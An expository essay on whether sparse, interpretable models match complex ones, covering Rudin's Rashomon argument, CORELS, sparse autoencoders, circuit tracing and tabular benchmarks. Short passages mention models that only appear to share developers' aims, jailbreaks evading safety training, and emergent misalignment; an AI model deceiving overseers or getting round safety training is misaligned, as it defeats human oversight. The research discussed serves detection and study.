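The team supported the third step by adding noise to four datasets and showing that the best depth for a decision tree fell as the noise increased. For the fourth, they measured Rashomon ratios on 19 datasets, using trees of one to seven levels and linear models with one to four features. The ratio fell as the models became more complex. They also flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and found that the number of depth-four trees in the Rashomon set rose, on average, with the noise.

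Arithmetic explains part of this. If random noise flips a fraction ρ of the labels, the gap between two models' error rates is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. With 20% of labels flipped, models that were wrong on 10% and 15% of cases appear wrong on 26% and 29%. The gap falls from five percentage points to three, so more models fall within a fixed margin ε.

Whether the complex model's advantage has really shrunk depends on the source of the noise. If the outcome itself is partly random, no model can predict that part, and the advantage really is smaller. But if clerks recorded the outcomes wrongly, the complex model is still five points better at predicting what actually happened, and the gap measured on the noisy test data is too small.

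Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments, although they prove it for one type of linear regression. The fourth step also compares each model only with the best in its own class, so a class of models that were all about equally poor could have a high ratio. The argument therefore relies on the third step, in which the simpler class predicts at least as well on held-out data.

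In her 2025 article, Rudin goes further than in 2018, arguing that a large Rashomon effect and an accuracy–simplicity trade-off generally don't occur together, and that very sparse models perform about as well as black boxes on most tabular datasets with noisy outcomes. As evidence, she cites her earlier article and a 2022 survey she co-wrote, *Interpretable machine learning: Fundamental principles and 10 grand challenges*. She still requires that there be enough noise and that the simpler functions represent the complex ones well enough.

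Rudin's disagreement with Breiman, who believed in the trade-off, is partly about which models count as simple. She thinks he had in mind linear models and CART trees. She also includes additive models and trees optimised as a whole. The difference can matter a great deal, because in a linear model the predicted risk of reoffending has to change at a constant rate with age, whereas in an additive model it can fall and then level off.

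Rudin also recalls a reply to Breiman from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac. Hoadley found that all his models with between 27 and 36 characteristics performed equally well on test data. His scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights on the same dataset. Breiman called this an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm and cites similar results on newer credit data from the same company.

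### Finding the simple model

A simple, accurate model is of little use if nobody can find it. Rudin describes the search as a problem of minimising two things at once:

fraction of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

Size could be the number of rules in a list, and λ is how much accuracy the analyst will give up to make the list one rule shorter. If λ is 0.01, the list gains a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the training cases. As with L0, training cannot solve this problem by small adjustments, and checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe.

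Rudin answers that problems that are hard in the worst case can still be solved in practice. CORELS, an algorithm she helped develop, uses theorems to rule out large groups of rule lists without checking them. It found the best list for a set of Florida criminal records in less than a minute, and she reports that the list's three rules predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. In 2025 she wrote that algorithms find accurate sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

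Listing every good tree is harder than finding one. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) report that computing the full set of good models, called the Rashomon set, still takes immense memory and time, even for sparse decision trees. Their algorithm approximates the set with far less of both and usually recovers almost all of it.

The existence results do not show how to find a simple model, or even whether a given dataset meets their conditions. Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest running several standard algorithms first. If the algorithms all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and a computationally intensive search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. Similar performance is only a hint, since their experiments also found it on datasets with small Rashomon ratios.

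Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more computing time and expertise to build, but argues that for a high-stakes decision, using a flawed model would be worse. If both methods were given the same computing time and expertise, the black box might still perform better. Rudin also responds to the objection that black boxes discover hidden patterns. She says an interpretable model might find the same patterns if they are strong enough to improve predictions, but that this depends on the researcher's ability to design a flexible enough model.

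An interpretable model can also be long. Rudin describes a lender whose model contains hundreds of conditions, any of which is enough to refuse a loan. A rejected applicant needs to see only the condition that applied to her. Such a model can cover many rare cases while keeping each explanation brief, which partly answers the worry that a short description would miss them.

### Images and language

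Individual pixels have no useful meaning, so an image model has to learn its own features. Rudin grants that deep learning has greatly improved accuracy on images, but she argues that developers can still build some interpretability into the network. Her example is a design from her own group that later work calls ProtoPNet.

ProtoPNet adds a layer of prototypes to the end of an ordinary image network. During training, this layer selects parts of training images that are typical of each class, such as the head of a blue jay, and the network learns to measure how similar two image parts are. Given a new photograph, it finds the parts that resemble its prototypes and bases its prediction on the weighted sum of the similarities for each class. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those in training images of that species.

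Rudin reports that such networks are harder to train but about as accurate as the black-box networks her group built them from. This is evidence against a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but it has little bearing on sparsity. The layers below the prototypes can remain dense, and a user who sees that the network rates two bird heads as similar may still not know why.

*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) presents what it describes as the first method for approximating Rashomon sets in computer vision, and uses it to find many near-optimal ProtoPNets. Because the set contains only ProtoPNets, it cannot show whether they match the accuracy of unconstrained networks.

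Rudin's 2025 article distinguishes more sharply between problems with and without noise. She writes that extremely complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language, and attributes this to the absence of noise, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which she wrote with colleagues, likewise gives as a contrasting case labels that a complicated function determines without noise. Her theory gives much less reason to expect a simple model to match a complex one on such problems.

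Language fits this division poorly. Many different words can follow the same text, so predicting the next word is noisy in Rudin's sense, yet large networks dominate the task. Noise therefore doesn't support her case unless her other condition also holds, that simple models come close to complex ones, and nobody has found a short rule list that comes close to a language model.

The Rashomon argument may still apply to language if researchers look for an understandable large network instead of a small model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) starts from the observation that many networks can perform equally well while working differently inside. Even a faithful explanation of a finished network describes only the one that training happened to produce. The paper's approach is to constrain training so that it leads to an interpretable network that performs equally well.

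## The view that models should be trained freely and explained afterwards

Most interpretability research on language models begins with a network that someone has already trained for performance, and leaves that training alone.

Researchers who work this way are mainly concerned with models that people already use. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. They argue that safety training and behavioural tests are unreliable against a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. A method that requires specially trained models cannot solve this problem in existing ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, similarly said in *Open source circuit tracing*, when it released some of its interpretability tools, that understanding of AI lags far behind progress in its capabilities.

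Retraining also takes a lot of compute. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, look for sparse structure in finished models, citing among other reasons the estimated compute that weight-sparse transformers require. Explaining one layer of a small model takes very little compute by comparison. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

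Finally, a post-hoc method analyzes the finished network without changing it, so it cannot make the network less accurate. If the explanation is poor, the developer loses only the work that went into it and can try another.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a popular post-hoc tool for language models. It relies on the superposition hypothesis, under which each feature may have its own direction in the layer's activation space even when features overlap across units. The SAE is trained to find these directions.

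Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used this version on OpenAI's GPT-4:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

It works as follows:

1. Researchers run the finished model on a large amount of text and record x, the activations at one layer, for each token. In Gemma-2-2B, x has 2,304 entries.
2. The encoder subtracts a constant b and multiplies the result by the weights W_enc. This gives a score for each of the SAE's own units, called latents. Korznikov's team used 73,728 latents, 32 times as many as the layer has dimensions.
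3. Applying TopK to the scores gives the sparse vector z.
4. The decoder W_dec holds one direction for each latent. It adds up the directions of the K active latents, scaled by their values in z, and adds b back. The result is x̂, the rebuilt activations.
5. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to reduce the squared distance between x and x̂. The language model's weights stay fixed.

An older version uses ReLU instead of TopK and adds an L1 penalty on z to the loss. With either version, a researcher or another language model then reads the passages that activate a latent and labels it, for example, as "legal terminology".

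An SAE can reconstruct activations closely and still misdescribe the features in them. Suppose a layer has two units, and an SAE has learned three directions in it, (1, 0) for questions, (0, 1) for French and (0.8, 0.6) for dogs. A text about dogs that is also faintly a question produces the activations 5 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (1, 0) = (5, 3). If the encoder scores each direction by its dot product with the activations, questions score 5, French 3 and dogs 5.8. With K = 1, the SAE keeps only dogs and rebuilds the activations as 5.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4.64, 3.48). The squared error is only about 1% of the squared length of the original activations, but the SAE's description omits the question feature and gives the dog feature a strength of 5.8 instead of 5.

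### The cost of a sparse description

An SAE moves the sparsity constraint from the model to its description. The model keeps its accuracy, and the cost appears as reconstruction error.

One measure of this error is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE fails to explain. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained a TopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B that left about 14% unexplained with 64 of its 65,536 latents active. For CLIP, a model that matches images to text, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) report less than 10% unexplained in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*. However, their SAE was less sparse, with about a fifth of its latents active.

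Adding latents helps only up to a point. Gao and Dupré la Tour's group fitted a formula to the errors of their GPT-4 SAEs, and one of its terms depends only on K, the number of active latents. This term is about 20% of the variance with 32 active latents and still about 18% with 128, however many latents the SAE has. The formula must fail for large enough SAEs, because an SAE with unlimited latents could give every possible activation its own latent, which would reconstruct the activations perfectly but be useless as an explanation. The group also found that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same error.

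The percentage of variance explained does not show how much the unexplained part affects the model's predictions, so the group replaced the activations at one late layer of GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents and measured how well the altered model predicted text. Its loss was what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older measure. The baseline for this measure is the loss when zeros replace all of the layer's activations, which ruins the model's predictions. For instance, if zeros raised the loss from 2 to 12, an SAE that raised it to 2.18 would score 98.2%. Even a rise of 0.18 can mean a large drop in a language model's capability.

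The GPT-4 result and the estimate for weight-sparse transformers both express the penalty for sparsity as an amount of compute, but they are hard to compare because the first covers a single layer of a large model and the second covers whole transformers that are much smaller. The penalties also affect different people. Users of GPT-4 still get the original model, while researchers get a description that leaves out something GPT-4 needs to predict as well as it does.

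Researchers can reduce the error by allowing more active latents, but Balagansky and colleagues found that ordinary SAEs with more active latents tended to be less interpretable. The supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability therefore reappears in the explanation, though it may be partly avoidable here too. When Balagansky and colleagues trained one SAE to reconstruct well at every K up to 128, its interpretability score was almost the same with 128 active latents as with 32. Another option is to explain the model on only one kind of text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs only on medical text and obtained better reconstructions, because the SAEs no longer used their limited latents on patterns common to all kinds of text.

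Using an SAE to change a model's behaviour can also make the model perform worse for its users. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* describes an attempt to make a model refuse unsafe requests by amplifying the features linked to refusal. The model became harder to trick, but its scores fell on several benchmarks, even when the prompts were safe.

### Tests on practical tasks

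An imperfect description may still be useful. In 2025, two groups tested whether SAEs improve probes, which are small classifiers that detect a property of a text from a model's activations. A probe might detect that a user is asking for help with a crime.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and trained probes on Gemma-2-9B. They expected SAEs to help most when data were scarce or noisy, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful concepts should, like other sparse models, overfit less. For each task, they picked the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and fitted a logistic regression to those. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations.

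To make the test realistic, they imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They checked whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved test results. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and get slightly worse test results on average. Adding SAE probes also gave no average benefit when there were few examples or the classes were unbalanced, and SAE probes did not beat logistic regression when some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for instance because they were in another language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

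In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team wrote that they had wanted SAEs to win. Several early results looked promising, but the advantage disappeared each time they found a stronger baseline.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a single task in more depth. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), and tested them on datasets and jailbreaks not used in training. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one 99.9% of the time. A probe that used one SAE latent could not fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts.

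They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructed activations, which isolates the effect of reconstruction error. Using these activations lowered the probe's score by only about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt, but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. An SAE can therefore discard information that matters mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that harmful intent may be an unusually hard concept for SAEs. It may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. Their comparison was also somewhat unfair to SAEs, because they had used an SAE to clean the data for both methods. The SAE had revealed that only the harmless training examples contained questions, so a probe could have classified examples by detecting question marks rather than harmful intent. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found such flaws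 with simpler tools. After these results, the DeepMind team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research but kept SAEs as a tool for investigating unexplained behaviour.

### Tracing computations in production models

Probing tests whether information is present in a model. Supporters of post-hoc methods have had more success describing how models produce particular outputs.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a transcoder, a relative of the SAE. An SAE rebuilds a layer's activations from those same activations, whereas a transcoder predicts the output of a block of the network from its input, so it can replace part of the computation. The team at Anthropic trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million features for Haiku.

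When transcoders replaced all the corresponding blocks in the research model, its most likely next token stayed the same in about half of the test cases. The team tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easy ones. To study a particular prompt, they add the missing part of each block's output back as an error term and hold the attention pattern fixed. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original, and the influence of each feature on later features becomes a simple sum. Finally, they remove the features that matter least, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

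In one example, the model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the letters D, A and G in the right positions. It does not show why attention moved information between these words, because the method takes the attention pattern as given.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a production model, without training a special version of it. One result, also known from Anthropic's summary *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, is that when Claude writes rhyming verse, it chooses the last word of a line before writing the rest.

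SAEs have also helped to explain undesirable behaviour in large models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied models that behave badly in general after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the base version of GPT-4o and used it to examine versions that had been trained further. They found persona-like features that control the bad behaviour.

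In 2026, Yan and colleagues instead made the description's weights sparse. They approximated a finished model's weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices, A and B, so that each unit between A and B connects a few inputs to a few outputs. They tested whether a proposed circuit was sufficient for a task by leaving its units unchanged and holding all others at their average values. They then held only the circuit's units at their averages to see whether the circuit was necessary.

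They compared these circuits with those from other post-hoc methods only when the replacements had nearly equal loss. Across tasks on models up to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-27B, their circuits needed fewer connections to pass the same tests. The method also used less than 1% of the data needed by competing replacements. This is the strongest recent evidence that sparse structure can be recovered after training with relatively little data. But they replaced only one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B. They replaced all the attention and feed-forward matrices only in GPT-2 Small, where they had to retrain the remaining non-zero values because the errors added up across layers.

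### The dispute over faithfulness

Critics ask whether features found after training are the ones the model uses. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few active latents, and many different sets of directions may achieve that.

Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They combined 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another design recovered only three of the 3,200. Good reconstruction is therefore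 weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features, and how many it finds depends heavily on how it enforces sparsity.

The usual reply is that researchers can check a feature by intervening on it. If a latent represents the country a city is in, changing it should change the model's answers about the country and nothing else. Researchers test this by replacing some of the latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

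Korznikov and colleagues found that this test can be too easy. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B but kept the decoder directions close to their random starting points. These SAEs scored 0.73 on causal editing, against 0.72 for ordinary SAEs, and came close to them on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on probing with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72).

This does not mean that SAE features are random. "Close" here meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and a direction that close to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the constrained SAEs had plenty of room to learn. When the team fixed the decoder completely, causal editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and in one design the explained variance fell from 0.85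 to 0.58. The team presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and does not reject the method.

Their results still weaken the causal reply. An intervention can show that changing a direction changes the output, but this doesn't show that the model uses that direction as a unit in its computation. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, some combination may produce the desired edit by chance.

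Circuit tracing allows a harder test, because a graph predicts how changing one feature will affect many other features as well as the output. Ameisen and colleagues made such changes in the original model and found that the effects generally matched the graphs' predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. They call this agreement mechanistic faithfulness, and they check it because two models can produce identical outputs through different mechanisms.

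Their error terms also partly address Rudin's complaint that a user can't tell when an explanation is wrong. For each prompt, the graph shows how much of the output depends on something the features don't capture, though not what that something is.

Smith and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be completely faithful for many purposes. A rough explanation could be enough to find the cause of a strange failure or to notice that a model is being deceptive. But it would be weak evidence that a model contains no dangerous behaviour, because it might leave that behaviour out.

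### Why researchers study finished models

Qin and colleagues attribute the focus on post-hoc methods to the belief that sparse training reduces accuracy. The people who develop these methods usually give other reasons. Barez and colleagues emphasise safety, Smith and colleagues want to debug and monitor existing systems, and Yan and colleagues want to avoid the compute that sparse training needs. Even if sparse training did not reduce accuracy, the models in use today would still be dense and need explaining. Most academic researchers also could not afford to retrain a leading model, but they can download an open one and study it.

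But the fact that dense models already exist doesn't explain why developers keep making new ones. They replace their main models regularly and could train the next one to be sparse. They probably care a great deal about the accuracy they expect to lose, although the extra compute might deter them even if they had no view about accuracy. The two concerns are hard to separate for a developer with a fixed budget. If a sparse model needs 100 times the compute to match a dense one, the sparse model that the developer can afford will be less accurate.

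Some researchers work on both approaches. Leo Gao led OpenAI's work on SAEs for GPT-4 in 2024 and its work on weight-sparse transformers a year later. The later work included an attempt to build bridges from small sparse models to existing dense ones.

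## Do sparse models match complex ones on tabular data?

Rudin makes her strongest claim about tables with meaningful columns. Such tables are also the easiest data to test it on, because very different kinds of model can learn from the same table.

### Rearrest in Florida

The best-known test uses records of people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used the records of 6,907 people, 46% of whom faced a new charge within two years. CORELS, the algorithm Rudin helped to develop, learned a short list of rules from these records. The list predicts a new charge for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no new charge for everyone else.

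Older rule learners mostly choose one rule at a time and can't tell how far the result is from the best one. CORELS proves that no other list has a lower score, meaning the share of training cases misclassified plus λ for each rule. For the Florida data λ was 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct the predictions for about 31 people to be worth adding. The algorithm could choose from about 122 conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". These make about 211 million different lists of four rules and 25 billion lists of five. CORELS avoids checking most of them by a method called branch and bound:

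1. It builds lists from the top, one rule at a time.
2. A rule list applies the first rule that fits a person, so later rules cannot undo the mistakes of earlier ones. The mistakes so far, plus λ for each rule so far, are therefore a lower bound on the score of every list with the same beginning.
3. If this bound is no lower than the score of the best complete list found so far, CORELS discards the beginning and every list that extends it.
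4. When no beginnings are left to extend, the best list found is optimal.

Suppose the best list so far scores 0.350, and the first two rules of another list already misclassify 34.5% of all cases. Any list that starts with those two rules must score at least 0.345 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.355, so CORELS drops them all, including nearly 1.7 million lists of five rules.

Other theorems let CORELS discard more. A rule that applies to less than a fraction λ of the cases can never reduce the error enough to offset its penalty. When two beginnings contain the same rules in a different order, CORELS needs to keep only the better one. If people with identical entries had different outcomes, any model must make at least as many errors as there are people in the smaller group, so CORELS can add those errors to the bound in advance.

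CORELS usually takes much longer to prove that a list is the best than to find it. On a set of New York police stops, with λ at 0.01, it found the best list in about a hundredth of a second and took another 70 seconds to complete the proof. With λ at 0.0025, the best lists had six to ten rules, and the whole run took nearly half an hour.

Such a proof applies only to the training data and to lists built from the given conditions, so accuracy on new cases needs a separate test. On people not used in training, the Florida lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%, a gap much smaller than the variation between test groups. Predicting no new charge for everyone would have been right 54% of the time. Angelino and colleagues also tried eight other learning methods, including random forests, AdaBoost (another ensemble method) and logistic regression, and found no statistically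 significant differences in accuracy.

The comparison favoured CORELS in some ways. CORELS learned from Broward County's own outcomes, whereas the COMPAS scores were assigned before those outcomes occurred. The team counted any COMPAS score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction of a new charge, which discards finer distinctions between scores. Seven of the eight other methods ran at default settings. All eight used yes/no features such as age bands, so a random forest could not use a person's exact age.

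Even so, fairer conditions might not have changed the result much. A list that used only age and number of earlier offences was again about as accurate as COMPAS, and Dressel and Farid (2018) matched COMPAS with a logistic regression on the same two facts. So many methods reach about the same accuracy probably because the records contain little else that predicts a new charge. Angelino and colleagues write that justice data don't yet support highly accurate predictions. The Florida result is good evidence that courts gain little from a secret model with more than 130 inputs, but it doesn't show how a sparse model would do on a problem where the data contain more predictive information.

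The task on the New York data was to predict whether a police officer who frisked someone would find a weapon, which happened in about 5% of 29,595 cases. Logistic regression, AdaBoost and support vector machines found the largest share of the weapons but also flagged the most unarmed people. CORELS found fewer weapons and raised relatively few false alarms. How it compares with the other models therefore depends on how many needless searches finding one weapon is worth.

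Angelino and colleagues also compared CORELS with a scoring system, a sparse model that adds up a few whole-number points. Goel and colleagues (2016) built it by cutting a regression from 7,705 variables to three, worth 3, 1 and 1 points. An officer would search anyone whose total reached a threshold. At a threshold of 2 or more, this system found less than a quarter of the weapons, and at 1 it required searches in over 30% of stops. The CORELS lists, with three to five rules, found at least 40% of the weapons while searching well under a quarter of the people stopped. Models of similar size can therefore perform very differently, and a poor result from one sparse model may be due to its form or how it was built.

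### The FICO credit challenge

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main US consumer credit score, asked researchers to predict whether applicants for a home equity credit line would repay it, and to explain the predictions. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes an entry that used only two rules, each with three conditions. The entrants reported that it was right 72% of the time, against about 74% for the best model of any kind. It won first place in an evaluation of clarity rather than accuracy, which tested how well data scientists could predict each model's output from its explanations.

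A model that is two percentage points less accurate than the best model makes 200 more mistakes per 10,000 applications, an increase of about 8%. A large lender might well pay to avoid that. The Fair Isaac scorecards that Hoadley described to Breiman had 27 to 36 characteristics, so their success does not show that six conditions are enough.

*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) presents a different entry, a two-layer additive model. It also makes Rudin's general claim that most learning methods perform almost equally well on this kind of data, perhaps after a little work on the features.

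### Sparse models and additive models

Many studies that defend interpretable models on tabular data rely on additive models, which need not be sparse. The strongest additive model is usually the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It learns a curve for each column by adding up many small trees, and it can include terms for pairs of columns. Anyone can look at a graph of how predicted risk changes with age, but a table with 200 columns normally produces 200 graphs, which is much more to read than a rule list that fits on a card.

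Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned all the models extensively, over 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. According to a later summary by Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, black boxes still came first on 14 of the 20 datasets, though the best additive models were close behind. That lead is not overwhelming, since black boxes would win 14 or more about 6% of the time if each side had an even chance on every dataset. The study supports the claim that additive models lose little accuracy, but it provides much less evidence about models with only a few rules or columns.

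Billa and colleagues' own experiment gives a better idea of how much further sparsity reduces accuracy. They tested 16 interpretable methods, and no black boxes, on 216 real datasets. EBMs performed best by a clear margin, both at predicting numbers and at yes-or-no classification. Single decision trees, which the team limited to six levels to keep them readable, did distinctly worse.

Comparisons within one family of models best isolate the effect of sparsity. Ordinary linear regression gives every column a coefficient, while Lasso adds an L1 penalty that sets many of them to zero. Billa and colleagues found that Lasso used far fewer terms but was about as accurate overall, and more accurate on tables with many columns. They also compared ordinary decision trees with GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse tree much as CORELS searches for the best rule list. GOSDT's trees were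 much smaller and only slightly less accurate, but took about 100 times as long to train. Both the linear models and the trees were much less accurate than EBMs. Lasso predicted better when it was also given squares and products of the columns, but it then needed many more terms.

Goldenberg, Caruana and colleagues (2020) compared several ways of training additive models and found that sparse ones, which use only a few columns, can also miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly, problems that an average can hide.

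In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested interpretable models and black boxes on two public-policy problems: predicting which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, and which of about 21,600 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. They tuned every model and measured its accuracy. They also measured precision in the top 25%, the share of correct predictions among the quarter of cases that a model ranks highest, because they assumed that a school could tutor only a quarter of its students and that tax assessors could visit only a quarter of the houses.

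| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: top 25% | Houses: accuracy | Houses: top 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 77% | 88% | 75% |
| Linear regression with Lasso | 87% | 70% | 87% | 74% |
| Linear regression with ridge | 87% | 70% | 87% | 74% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |

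The best interpretable model came within one percentage point of the best black box in ordinary accuracy on both problems. On the housing problem, however, XGBoost's precision was seven points higher than that of any interpretable model. If assessors visited the quarter of houses ranked highest by XGBoost, about 380 more of their visits would be to houses above the price limit than if they used the best interpretable model. Most houses are cheap and easy to classify, so ordinary accuracy barely reflects this difference in ranking, which matters to the people who use the model.

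The choice of interpretable model also mattered on the student data. Logistic regression performed about as well as XGBoost, but the decision tree was seven points less accurate and far worse at ranking. Lasso, which can set coefficients to zero, scored the same as ridge regression, which only shrinks them, though the tuning may have chosen a weak Lasso penalty that removed few columns. Bell and colleagues also warn that two student features included information from the year they were predicting. That made the task easier for every model and may have narrowed the differences between them.

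### When leaving columns out helps

Leaving out weak columns can help when there are few cases, as the earlier example with ten features showed, but it can still reduce accuracy when there are many weak columns. Suppose an outcome depends on one strong column and 50 weak ones, all independent. Each weak column contributes 0.01 to the outcome's variance, and noise contributes 1. Together the weak columns contribute 0.5, which no sparse model can recover from the strong column.

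With 100 cases, a least-squares model that uses all 51 columns has an expected squared error of about 2.1, because it estimates the 50 small coefficients badly. A model that uses only the strong column has an error of about 1.5. With 1,000 cases, the full model's error falls to about 1.05, while the sparse model's stays at 1.5. The full model matches the sparse one at about 150 cases, or at about 450 if the noise variance is 4 instead of 1. More noise therefore extends the range of sample sizes in which sparsity helps, but when there are many weak independent signals, the model that uses them always predicts better with enough data.

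A ridge penalty can also prevent this kind of overfitting by shrinking the 50 weak coefficients almost to zero. Leaving them out is the extreme case of shrinking them, so a dense model with a well-chosen penalty should do at least as well as the sparse one at any sample size. This is one reason sparse models tie with well-tuned black boxes more often than they beat them.

Results on real datasets mostly fit this pattern. On the classification tables that Billa and colleagues studied, methods usually performed similarly when there were few rows or few columns, but GOSDT's sparse trees performed worse than other methods on larger and wider tables. Some of that gap may come from the search for a tree rather than from sparsity, since the team gave each final model only 300 seconds of training on one processor core. Methods also performed more similarly when a case's nearest neighbour often had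 the opposite outcome. The team treats such mismatches between neighbours as a sign of noise, but a complicated boundary between the classes can also produce them.

### Boosted trees, ensembles and foundation models since 2025

The black boxes in these comparisons were mostly forests and boosted trees, and newer methods have since overtaken them. *TabArena* (2025) is a regularly updated benchmark of 51 tabular datasets that ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating system. At launch, its top 15 entries were all boosted trees, neural networks or foundation models, with no additive model, linear model or single tree among them.

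An Elo rating depends on how often one method beats another, regardless of the margin. A model that lost by a tenth of a percentage point on every dataset would rank low, yet Rudin would count it as a success. The ranking is therefore consistent with the small gaps that Kruschel and colleagues found.

Many of the top entries also average the predictions of several differently tuned models. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, reports that this averaging is essential to show what the models can do. RealMLP, a neural network, was rated 1,349 without it and 1,569 with it. On the usual Elo scale, that means the averaged version would beat the single model on about 78% of datasets. Averaging several additive models can still produce an additive model, with one averaged curve per column, but averaging 20 short rule lists doesn't produce a short rule list. The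 sparsest models therefore can't use this method without losing the shortness that makes them readable.

Tabular foundation models pose a harder problem for sparse models. A model such as TabPFN is trained in advance on a very large number of tables, many of them artificial. It then reads the labelled rows of a new table and predicts the missing outcomes, much as a language model continues a text. In *TabArena*'s 2025 results, the second version of TabPFN was rated 1,414, behind the best boosted trees. However, it came first on 11 datasets, more than any other entry in the top 15.

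Newer versions of the foundation models seem to have moved ahead. AIMultiple, a technology-research firm, compared models by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one. On tables of up to 1,000 rows, foundation models took the top nine places. With purely numeric columns, the best, LimiX-2, averaged 93.7% and logistic regression 91.2%. When some columns held categories, logistic regression fell to 77.5%, which may partly reflect how the testers encoded the categories. On numeric tables with more than 10,000 rows, three foundation models including TabPFN-3.5 averaged 99.6%, against 97.0% for XGBoost. These large tables were probably unusually easy, given such high scores. The figures also come from a commercial website, so they deserve less trust than a peer-reviewed benchmark.

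If the figures are roughly right, the gap between interpretable models and the best available ones has widened since Kruschel and colleagues' study. This is an inference from the progress of black-box models, since none of the figures is for an EBM, a sparse tree or a rule list. The results on small tables matter most, because sparsity was supposed to help there. The usual argument is that a flexible model overfits because it has to learn everything from the few rows it is given. But a foundation model has already learned from other tables which patterns are likely, so it can be flexible without relying only on those rows.

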